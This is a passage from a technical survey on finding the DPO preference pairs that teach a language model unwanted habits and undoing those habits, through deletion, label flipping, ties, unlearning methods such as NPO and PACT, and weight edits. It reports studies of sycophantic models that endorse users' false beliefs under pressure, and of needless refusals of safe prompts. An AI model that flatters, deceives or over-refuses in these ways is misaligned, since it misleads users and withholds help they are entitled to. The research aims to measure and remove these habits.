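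| Ranking method | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 3,000 flipped | 12,000 flipped | 30,000 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the activation vector ranked highest, about 8% of the data, removed 63% of the harmful replies, and flipping the same pairs removed 78%. These results show that the ranking found pairs that contributed to the behaviour.

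Smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. Deleting a few per cent of the pairs at random should change almost nothing, but the three models trained that way ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%. Two DPO runs on nearly the same data can apparently differ by more than a point, and each cell appears to come from a single run. The published margins of error, at most half a point, account only for the choice of test prompts.

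Random flipping also lowered the harmful rate, by 35% at 30,000 pairs, probably because it weakens everything the model learns from DPO. Flipping a random share $p$ of the labels shrinks the average push in every direction to $1 - 2p$ of its former size. For 30,000 pairs that is 84%, so random flipping should act much like mixing the weights with λ = 0.84. If the SFT model's harmful rate were 0.5%, keeping 84% of the learned increase in log-odds would give a rate of 5.0%, close to the 4.96% observed. The fit is worse for 12,000 flips, where the same calculation gives 6.5% but the observed rate was 5.16%.

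Flipping the 30,000 top-ranked pairs removed 5.97 points, but random flips would have removed 2.67, so the ranking deserves credit for only part of the reduction. At 12,000 pairs, choosing which pairs to flip by activation vector did worse than choosing them at random.

At 3,000 pairs, deleting beat flipping for all three ranking methods. This is surprising, because deleting a pair only removes its push towards the behaviour, whereas flipping also adds an equal push in the opposite direction, so to a first approximation it should do twice as much. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that it takes a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the remaining bad ones. That doesn't explain why deleting the same 3,000 pairs worked better. Only repeated runs could show how much of the difference is due to chance.

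### What flipping costs

The table compares the retrained models on school maths (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval) and the share of safe prompts they wrongly refuse (XSTest).

| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
| Original DPO | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 deleted, activation vector | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 flipped, activation vector | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |
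| 30,000 flipped, random | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |

Deleting pairs did little damage. Flipping the top-ranked pairs undid 23% of DPO's improvement in maths and 58% of its reduction in needless refusals, though the refusal figures have standard errors of about two points. Random flips did about the same damage, so the damage comes mostly from flipping that many labels, whichever pairs they belong to.

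One reason may be that flipping a pair makes the lower-graded reply the chosen one, while deleting the pair does not. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen replies and less on that of the rejected ones.

Some of the flipped labels may also have been right. The scores of the 378,341 pairs form a roughly bell-shaped curve around zero, with no gap between responsible pairs and the rest, so 30,000 is an arbitrary cut-off. In one high-scoring pair, the user asks for an insult in medieval English. The chosen reply calls its target dumber than a turnip, and the rejected one refuses. Many people would agree with that label. Flipping it teaches the model to refuse a harmless joke, and enough such flips could account for some of the extra refusals.

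For this behaviour, a correction without retraining would match deletion if it brought the harmful rate below 3%, kept the GSM8K score at about 72% and kept refusals of safe prompts below 10%. To match flipping, it would have to lower the harmful rate to about 1.7%, but could lose four points in maths.

### Gradients, judges and the price of a ranking

Gradient-based attribution estimates how training on a pair would change the model's weights. Xiao and Aranguri adapted one such method, LESS. They trained a low-rank adapter on 5% of the data, computed the gradient of the DPO loss for each pair, and compared these gradients with those of 150 artificial pairs in which the chosen reply was harmful. Training on a pair whose gradient points the same way moves the weights towards harmful compliance.

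Gradients and the toxicity judge did better than the activation vector when the researchers deleted 3,000 pairs. At 30,000 deletions, the activation vector did best and the gradient ranking had become much worse. The researchers suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs unlike the test cases, while similarity between hidden states reflects meaning and stays reliable further down the ranking. This explanation is plausible, but the result comes from single runs.

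Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. On a consumer graphics card, the activation ranking took 36 hours and cost about $10. These figures leave out the search for the 150 example prompts. That search involved 3.2 million replies (8,000 requests, two versions of each, two checkpoints and 100 replies per combination), and a judge model had to score them all. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge needed only a written instruction, so asking a judge may be cheaper overall for a habit that is easy to describe. The main table also required 24 full DPO runs, one for each cell.

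### Removing whole source models

The replies in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 language models, so the researchers also checked which models' chosen replies appeared most often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair containing a reply from the four most over-represented models. The best version ranked pairs by their highest similarity to any of the 150 separate behaviour vectors, rather than their similarity to the average vector. The four models it identified were two InternLM models, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o. Deleting their pairs lowered the harmful rate to 1.17%, the best result of all, with GSM8K at 74.2%.

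This deletion is much less selective than deleting 30,000 pairs. The four models wrote the chosen reply in 92,622 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, and the deletion also covered pairs where they wrote only the rejected reply. The models were only slightly over-represented in the top 3,000, which included about 1.1% to 1.4% of their chosen replies, compared with 0.8% of all pairs.

Ranking by the averaged vector selected four models that had written 99,004 chosen replies, and removing their data left a harmful rate of 2.33%. The four models selected by the gradient method had written 49,159 chosen replies, and the four selected by the judge had written 32,099. Removing each group's data left higher harmful rates, 3.28% and 3.03% respectively. No run removed four models at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right models and how much from deleting more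 data.

### How unwanted preferences get into the pairs

In OLMo 2, GPT-4o had graded the replies, and it sometimes ranked compliance above refusal, as people also do. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two replies in each pair, which gave 32 features per dataset, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how each feature affected a reply's chance of winning, controlling for length. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on anonymous replies, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points, so a developer who mixes such datasets trains on contradictory labels.

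Movva and colleagues then flipped the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test where guessing scores 25% rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. This correction was more precise than the one for OLMo 2, perhaps because the feature directly matched the fault in the labels. But a reward model only scores replies, so the experiment doesn't show how a DPO model trained on the same pairs would behave.

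Unwanted preferences can enter even when every label is correct. Some developers save the cost of a judge by having a large and a small model answer each prompt and always labelling the larger model's reply as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that this turns the larger model's mannerisms into preferences. Suppose it uses some style feature in a share $p_c$ of its replies, and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when the replies do not differ in it, can identify the chosen reply with accuracy

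$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of replies and the smaller one in 30%, bold type alone identifies the chosen reply 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure. Bold type can also be more common in chosen replies on one subject and in rejected replies on another, so an average over the whole dataset may hide the pattern.

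In pairs from two Qwen3 models, the chosen reply was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in judge-ranked data from many models. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, but in one such set, a simple classifier that saw only formatting still ranked the chosen maths answer above the rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the classifier's accuracy was 100%.

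Training a small OLMo 2 model on data from two generators lowered its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while the original data from many models raised it by 4.8 points. Among the models Curci and colleagues trained, those trained on two-generator data learned to rank their training pairs much more accurately, which suggests they had learned the generators' mannerisms. Using nine generators, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of four models. The researchers did not retrain with the formatting differences removed, so they have not shown directly that those differences caused the poor results.

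### When a correlation becomes a preference

Longer replies may also be better replies, and a model that learns from such pairs will not necessarily learn to value length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out when it does, for a simplified model in which the implicit reward is a weighted sum of features and margins are small. Take one feature for quality, $c$, and one for length, $s$. For each pair, subtract the rejected reply's value from the chosen one's. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences, $S_{cc}$ and $S_{ss}$ the average squared differences, and $S_{cs}$ the average product of the two. Their general solution then reduces to a learned weight on length of

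$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{S_{cc}\,\mu_s - S_{cs}\,\mu_c}{S_{cc}S_{ss} - S_{cs}^2}$$

Suppose $S_{cc} = S_{ss} = 1$, $S_{cs} = 0.4$ and $\mu_c = 0.5$. If chosen replies are longer by 0.2 on average, the weight on length is zero, because their better quality fully explains the extra length. If they are longer by 0.4, the model learns to prefer longer replies. If chosen and rejected replies are equally long on average, it learns to prefer shorter ones.

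The paper concludes that a difference in averages or a correlation with quality will generally produce an unwanted weight. But in this simplified model, the two terms in the numerator cancel when annotators judge quality alone and the model can detect quality, so a correlation between length and quality produces no unwanted weight. The unwanted weight appears when something rewards length itself, such as biased annotators or a pair of generators that differ in length.

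More pairs from the same source don't help, because they leave all these averages unchanged. The paper instead proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in the unwanted feature, with the winner chosen by coin flip. Ties increase $S_{ss}$ without changing the numerator. In the example with a difference of 0.4, enough ties to double $S_{ss}$ would reduce the weight on length by 54%.

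Ties on which the model is already indifferent have no effect, so in *Selective Tie Learning* Moya and colleagues choose those with the largest margins under a model trained on the original pairs. In one experiment, safe replies usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in the training data but fewer in the test data. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 500 selected ties chose the safe reply 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ones. The method requires retraining and a way to change the unwanted feature without changing quality, but not finding the pairs that caused the problem. Deleting emojis is easy, but removing flattery from a reply usually changes its content too.

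### Deleting against flipping in other datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, retraining Llama-3-8B with DPO each time. Five of the methods for finding bad pairs were tested in two versions, one deleting the pairs and one flipping them. Deletion gave the higher average score from a separate reward model in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The most reliable method deleted a pair when a majority of six reward models ranked its two responses opposite to the label. On a safety dataset, this raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.2.

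Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from one dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither reply to these prompts was good, so neither should have been preferred. Flipping a pair helps only if the rejected reply should have been preferred, as in OLMo 2's clearest cases, where the rejected reply was an appropriate refusal.

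*RLTHF* (2025) reports a net benefit from flipping. Its procedure trains a reward model on all the labels, then flips those that contradict the reward model's rankings. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset. DPO models trained on the flipped data did better against the SFT model. Yeh and Li tried a similar rule on HH-RLHF and found that flipping lowered the average reward score from 6.0 to 5.2. The two experiments measured success differently, and neither examined one specific behaviour.

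A milder option is to give suspect pairs less weight. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) detected 98% of wrong labels when the errors were obvious, as with careless clicks, and 70% when they were less obvious. The gain was small when the errors followed a bias towards an irrelevant feature, which is the kind that trains a habit into a model. The method also needed clean validation data for tuning.

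Attribution is difficult partly because a label doesn't show why a reply was chosen. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) calls this attribution ambiguity, since the reply may have won for its citations, clarity or length. It proposes choosing a criterion first and then writing pairs that differ in it, which prevents the problem in new data but does not repair a model trained on old data.

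### When no small group of pairs is responsible

Sycophancy may not be traceable in this way. Blank and colleagues applied attribution with an activation vector to OLMo 3's preference data and deleted up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs. Sycophancy barely fell, although the same procedure worked for other behaviours. Replacing DPO with any of six related training methods left sycophancy as high or higher.

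They conclude that the sycophancy in the preference data came from the models that wrote the replies and was spread across many pairs. Much of OLMo 3's data pairs a larger model's reply with a smaller one's. If the larger model is slightly more agreeable in everything it writes, training on each pair makes the new model a little more agreeable, and deleting some pairs leaves the same signal in the rest. Training on the most sycophantic pairs from this kind of data did not make the model much more sycophantic, but training on the most sycophantic pairs from an older, more varied dataset did.

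The standard set by the OLMo 2 experiments therefore applies to habits that come from identifiable pairs. If a habit is diffuse, a developer may have no particular pairs to flip, even with all the data and enough computing power to rerun DPO.

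## Unlearning preference pairs with short corrective training

Rerunning DPO takes about as much compute as the original run, and it helps only if the developer can find the responsible pairs. Unlearning takes less compute because it is a short training run on the tuned model. The examples to unlearn can be the original pairs or, if a habit is spread across too many pairs to trace, new replies that display it.

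Most unlearning methods were developed to make models forget facts, such as private details or passages from copyrighted books. Unlearning a preference has an added difficulty, because a correction that goes too far will teach the model the opposite preference. For example, a model that flattered its users will become harsh with them.

### Four corrective updates

Suppose annotators chose a flattering reply, $y_w$, over a candid one, $y_l$. Let $m$ be the pair's margin and $\hat r$ the implicit reward of the flattering reply. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so the first three updates in this table all make the flattering reply less likely relative to the candid one.

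| Update | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the original pair | $\log \sigma(m)$ | $\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m$ |
| DPO on the flipped pair | $-\log \sigma(-m)$ | $\sigma(m)\,\nabla m$ |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) on the flattering reply | $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\hat r)$ | $2\sigma(\hat r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ |
| Any of these with a retain penalty | $L_{\text{forget}} + c\,L_{\text{retain}}$ | $\nabla L_{\text{forget}} + c\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}$ |

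Gradient ascent reverses the original training by maximising the DPO loss. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives NPO by deleting the chosen reply from the DPO loss. This leaves only a reply to avoid, so NPO doesn't need a candid reply.

The retain penalty protects behaviour the developer wants to keep. It can be the ordinary training loss on good replies, or the KL divergence from the tuned model on unrelated prompts. When unlearning preferences, the DPO loss on pairs that reflect wanted preferences is another natural choice.

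### Forgetting a preference or learning its opposite

For a single pair, gradient ascent and flipped DPO move the weights in the same direction but at different speeds. The table shows how strongly each one lowers the margin, as a multiple of $\nabla m$. The last column is for training equally on the pair and its flip.

| Margin | Gradient ascent | Flipped pair | Pair and flip equally |
|---|---|---|---|
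| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

Flipped DPO starts fast on a well-learned preference, but it doesn't stop once the preference is gone. At $m = 0$ its updates still have a weight of 0.5, and they continue to push the model towards the opposite preference, though ever more weakly. Gradient ascent is worse because it starts slowly and speeds up after the preference has reversed.

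Training equally on both versions has the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

and its gradient, $(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2})\nabla m$, is zero only at $m = 0$. This is the same idea as the coin-flip ties that Moya and colleagues add to preference data. Giving the flip a share $p$ of the weight moves the minimum to $m = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$, so a 60:40 mix aims for a mild reversal, at −0.41.

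The meaning of a zero margin depends on which model serves as the reference. If it is the SFT model, a margin of zero means that tuning has had no net effect on this comparison. If it is the tuned model, as is usual in unlearning methods, the margin is zero before the correction begins, so training equally on a pair and its flip would hold the unwanted preference in place.

A model retrained without one flattering pair would probably still learn some flattery from similar pairs, so its margin on that pair would be above zero. Neutralising the pair sets the margin to zero, which is lower than deletion would leave it, and flipping pushes it lower still. Flipping suits pairs with wrong labels, and neutralising suits pairs in which neither reply deserved to win.

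Overshooting is a known risk in work on social bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trains a model to forget stereotypes while retaining anti-stereotypes, and changes the mix of data during training to keep the bias from reversing. It reports that bias fell without reversing.

### The cost to a neighbouring preference

The three-reply example shows how these updates can unintentionally change other preferences. Suppose each reply's score can change freely, and the developer wants to undo the preference for flattery over curtness.

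| Model | Helpful | Curt | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Tuned | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Pair and flip equally, until the margin is zero | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Flipped pair, until the margin has fully reversed | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| NPO on the flattering reply, until it returns to 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Neutralising the flattery pair cuts flattery below its reference rate, but it also makes the curt reply more likely again, which halves the wanted margin between helpful and curt. Full reversal eliminates that margin and leaves a model that gives mostly curt replies. The curt reply is the rejected one in both pairs, so undoing one pair partly undoes the other.

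NPO does much better in this case, partly by luck. Lowering one reply's log-probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so nearly all the lost probability went to the helpful reply, which was already the most likely of the others. If the most likely alternative had been a different kind of flattery, NPO would have promoted that instead. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls a related result of badly applied gradient ascent the squeezing effect.

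### Why gradient ascent runs away

The weights in the margin table also show why gradient ascent is unstable. Suppose that each training step lowers the margin by 0.1 times the weight, starting from zero. After 100 steps, the margin is about −9 with gradient ascent and −2.2 with flipped DPO. After 1,000 steps, the margins are about −99 and −4.6. Gradient ascent's weight approaches 1, so the margin keeps falling at a nearly constant rate. The weight for flipped DPO shrinks roughly as $e^m$, so its margin falls only logarithmically. In a real network, those steps also change parameters that other replies depend on.

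NPO has a similar brake. Its weight, $2\sigma(\hat r)$, can be written as

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before unlearning, which here is the tuned model. The weight begins at 1. With β = 0.1, it has dropped to 0.09 once the log-probability of the whole reply has fallen by 30. For a reply of 100 tokens, that means each token has become only about a quarter less likely. As β approaches zero the brake disappears, and NPO turns into gradient ascent on the unwanted reply.

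Zhang and colleagues proved that negative preference optimization (NPO) moves parameters away from their starting point more slowly than gradient ascent does in logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples. The distance grows logarithmically with the number of training steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent. The theorem doesn't determine when to stop NPO training, so a developer still has to choose.

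Gradient ascent and NPO were then tested on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated quickly. When it had to forget 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed the benchmark's test for meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's general performance. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, perhaps because the retain loss preserved the ordinary form of an answer while NPO removed the content. Raising it further, from 2 to 5, made forgetting worse again.

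NPO can still damage a model. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which an NPO-trained model answered one question with a string of repeated words and gave the wrong name for an author it was supposed to remember. The paper attributes such failures to the lack of any positive target.

NPO can also slow unlearning in the wrong places. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) found that it unlearns unevenly and is ineffective on short replies. If that holds for style, NPO could remove a flattering paragraph but leave a two-word compliment at the start of an answer. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed reference with the model's current confidence in each token. With β = 1, the weight is the token's probability $p$, so a token at 90% gets a weight of 0.9 and one at 5% gets 0.05. They report a better balance between forgetting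 and general ability, but they too tested knowledge rather than preferences.

### Where the lost probability goes

Flipped DPO may not solve the problem of the missing target. It has a reply to promote as well as one to suppress, but DPO can make both replies in a pair less likely, as the first section explained, so the promoted one may lose probability too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to replies as good as the promoted one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

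It happens even with one prompt and one-word replies. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The explanation lies in the stored token vectors $e_w$. Training moves the hidden state along $e_{\text{No}} - e_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the logit of each other token $z$ in proportion to

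$$\langle e_z,\; e_{\text{No}} - e_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

Suppose each vector were a single number, 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The difference between "Yes" and "No" is 2, so the shift adds 2 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from that of "No". Any shift that lowers the logit of "Never" also raises that of "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts. They trained each model on pairs of its own replies, preferring refusals to compliance, but for more than 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

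They predict which pairs will do this by summing the final hidden states over each reply's tokens, giving $S_w$ and $S_l$, and computing

$$\langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two replies similarly. On UltraFeedback, as predicted, the higher a group of pairs scored, the more probability its chosen replies lost. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict this drop. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen reply also prevented the collapse, but raised refusal rates less.

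This creates a problem for targeted corrections. Matched pairs that differ in little besides flattery isolate the habit best, but the model may also represent their replies most similarly. Length adds to the problem, because high-scoring pairs often have a rejected reply that is longer than the chosen one, and flipping a pair that taught padding makes the longer reply the rejected one. Computing the score takes one pass over the data, so developers should do it before any training.

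The size of the update on the rejected reply contributes too. The DPO gradient with respect to the rejected reply's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as that reply becomes rare. Cho and colleagues replace this probability with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = a\,\pi_\theta + (1-a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

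Suppressing the rejected reply can then lower the loss only by a limited amount. For a single pair, if training starts at the reference and the loss never rises, the chosen reply keeps at least a fraction $1-a$ of its original probability. A correction starts from the tuned model, so a developer has to use that model as the reference to get this guarantee.

Adding a supervised loss seems less promising. At common settings (β = 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1), this loss pushes the model toward the chosen reply at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the push doesn't weaken as the model learns the pair. A long correction could therefore mainly teach the model to imitate the replacement replies.

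The rejected reply's contribution may also depend on how long training lasts. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split DPO's gradient into the part that promotes chosen replies and the part that suppresses rejected ones. At each checkpoint, they tested whether each part was moving the model towards its final answers. On prompts like those in training, most of that movement came from promoting the chosen replies. On prompts from another dataset, the suppressing part at first worked against the final answers and only later moved the model towards them. A short correction might therefore end before suppression has had its full effect on unfamiliar prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this for flipped pairs.

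### Choosing which replies to unlearn

A developer may have thousands of bad replies, and unlearning all of them may not be best. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, tested this on Llama 2 by unlearning 150 random groups of 32 bad replies and measuring the change in a reward score. The score rose for some groups and fell for others.

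Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), estimates these effects in advance. Let $J(\theta)$ be the model's average reward and let $\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a bad reply. Unlearning that reply with weight ω, under a penalty on the squared change in the weights, alters the reward by about

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J \cdot \nabla \ell$$

The change is positive if making the reply more likely would lower the average reward. U2A then works in rounds:

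1. Unlearn the current selection, using its current weights.
2. Estimate how much each remaining reply would add to the reward, and select those that would add most.
3. Adjust the weights to maximise the reward, with a penalty, $\sum_i \sqrt{\omega_i}$, that favours a small selection.

(The paper describes this penalty as convex, but a square root is concave. The search can therefore settle on a selection that isn't the best one.)

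Feng and colleagues tested U2A on SafeRLHF for harmfulness, UltraFeedback for usefulness and HaluEval for hallucination. They compared it with retraining without the bad replies, with DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning method), and with three ways of unlearning every bad reply: gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and NPO. The table shows the SafeRLHF results, with each cell giving the success rate of harmful requests on one of four measures, then perplexity.

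| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84% / 8.5 | 85% / 7.6 |
| Retrained without the bad replies | 60% / 8.9 | 74% / 10.4 |
| Gradient ascent on all bad replies | 79% / 7.0 | 83% / 20.4 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | 11% / 11.0 | 16% / 17.9 |
| NPO on all bad replies | 84% / 5.1 | 86% / 11.2 |
| NPO with U2A | 83% / 5.3 | 70% / 20.2 |

Selecting and weighting the replies made gradient ascent far more effective but helped NPO much less. On another of the four measures, NPO with U2A made Llama 3.1 worse, raising the success rate from 15% to 23%.

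On UltraFeedback, gradient ascent with U2A was competitive with methods that also learn from good replies. Its length-controlled win rate for Llama 3.1 was 24.8%, compared with 25.3% for DPO and 23.4% for PPO. For Llama 2 it was 20.1%, compared with 16.6% for DPO and 17.1% for PPO. On SafeRLHF with Llama 2, it had no clear advantage over DPO or PPO. The estimated gain from unlearning was near zero for most of the bad replies, and unlearning more of them eventually stopped helping or did slight harm.

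Feng and colleagues take the better-than-retraining scores as evidence that retraining isn't the best standard for alignment. That is reasonable if the goal is a higher reward, but a model that outscores the retrained one has changed in ways beyond forgetting, just as flipping a pair does more than delete a preference. U2A also needs a trustworthy reward, and DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model. If the reward model scores flattery highly, U2A will not unlearn flattering replies. The method's formulation also assumes a model trained to imitate its data, so these results do not show that it can undo what a model learned from pairs through DPO.

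### Unlearning a tendency

A model can learn to avoid the particular wordings of a fact, but flattery can take any number of forms. To address this, *RepSelect* (2026) uses 250 sycophantic replies as its forget set and 250 impartial replies to the same questions as its retain set, so the model can keep answering while it unlearns the tendency. It measures success by how unlikely the model has become to produce 200 new sycophantic replies, though the model could still flatter in words that none of those replies contain.

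Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, come closest to testing this kind of correction on sycophancy. They asked two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models factual questions, once neutrally and once with a system prompt that made agreement the goal and a user who stated a wrong belief. They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly without pressure but endorsed the user's error under pressure. A similar set covered misstatements under an assigned persona. For each correction, they trained a low-rank adapter for 500 steps on one example at a time, a tiny amount of training compared with OLMo 2's DPO stage.

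NPO left much of the deception in place. The models tended to drop the false claim but keep the sycophantic tone, as one would expect from a loss that only penalizes unwanted replies. Training the models to give their own neutral answers under pressure removed nearly all the deception, but it also taught them to ignore the system prompt. They no longer followed harmless instructions or kept secrets. Tang and Khanna call this failure context blindness, and ordinary ability tests don't detect it.

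The paper's method, PACT, keeps the honest answer but begins the model's reasoning with a short acknowledgement of the pressure and a decision not to give in. It also trains on harmless system-prompt tasks as a retain set. Deception on new questions fell from 50–67% to 1–2.5%, and the models still used their system prompts normally. On a combined score for forgetting and retaining, PACT reached 0.94 and 0.86 on the two models, compared with at most 0.77 and 0.60 for the other methods.

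These results support training the model on a complete replacement reply, with a retain set drawn from the situations that trigger the habit. For flattery after a user's mistake, the retain set would include conversations in which the user is right. However, the sycophancy here was mostly a response to explicit instructions, and the experiments do not show that DPO caused it. A habit that preference tuning has made the model's default might be harder to remove.

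### How far a reversal spreads

A corrective update on one pair could change only that prompt, the same preference on other prompts, or something unrelated. For small steps, the mathematics is simple. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, a flipped update on pair $i$ changes the margin of pair $j$ by about

$$\Delta m_j \approx -\eta\,\sigma(m_i)\,\nabla m_i \cdot \nabla m_j$$

The correction generalises well if the product of gradients is large for other flattering pairs and near zero for everything else. A developer can compute these products before training, although the gradients will change over a longer run.

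The best available measurements concern refusals. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to make two 7-billion-parameter models stop refusing requests in one domain, then measured refusals in others. The table gives refusal rates before and after unlearning refusals in the "safety" domain, along with accuracy on MMLU exam questions. In the rows marked "with retain set", the models were also trained on refusals from the other domains and on harmless examples.

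| Model | Safety (target) | Cybersecurity | Bias | Privacy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 94% | 67% | 97% | 28% | 59% |
| Mistral, after | 37% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 58% |
| Mistral, with retain set | 41% | 70% | 57% | 18% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, before | 98% | 93% | 100% | 32% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, after | 18% | 13% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, with retain set | 16% | 55% | 70% | 25% | 70% |

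The correction changed behavior well beyond its target, but the MMLU scores did not reveal this. In both models, cybersecurity refusals fell about as much as the safety refusals that the researchers meant to remove. Using the retain set reversed some of the unintended changes, but of the other domains in the table, only cybersecurity in Mistral recovered fully.

Unlearning a narrower target caused less spillover. When Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity refusals in Mistral, refusal rates fell from 67% to 6% for cybersecurity, from 94% to 64% for safety, and by only two points for biased requests. They link the difference in spillover to the models' hidden states. In Mistral, the safety direction overlapped with the directions for all the other domains, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with the one for safety. They call the spillover emergent misalignment, though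 that term usually implies a broader failure than lost refusals.

Refusal may spread unusually easily, since refusals look much the same whatever the request. Flattery and padding also appear on every subject, so correcting them may generalise well across prompts but also affect encouragement or thoroughness. But if the update is as sensitive to wording as the implicit reward is, it may fix little beyond the training pairs.

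No published experiment appears to apply a short flipped-pair correction to a DPO model and measure all three kinds of change. OLMo 2 would suit such an experiment because Xiao and Aranguri have already ranked its preference pairs and rerun DPO without the top-ranked ones. A researcher could start from the released DPO checkpoint, apply each corrective update to the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, and compare the harmful-reply rate with the 2.9% that followed deletion and the 1.7% that followed flipping. Margins on the corrected pairs, on new prompts with the same fault and on unrelated pairs would show how far the reversal had spread.

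## Whether corrections last

Steering and guided decoding work only while the serving system applies them, so anyone who copies the weights and runs them on ordinary software gets the uncorrected model. Weight edits and unlearning change the weights themselves, so copies of the model include the correction. Later changes to the weights can weaken it, however, and people who download open models routinely fine-tune or compress them.

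A developer can turn some forms of steering into weight edits. To project out a direction $d$ of length 1, the developer changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top} W$$

The edited matrices no longer produce any output along $d$, and the model takes no more compute to run. Adding a multiple of $d\,d^{\top}W$ to $W$ instead amplifies the direction. The constant offset used in ordinary steering can't be built into a weight matrix this way, because it needs a separate bias term, which many models lack.

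### Fine-tuning after the correction

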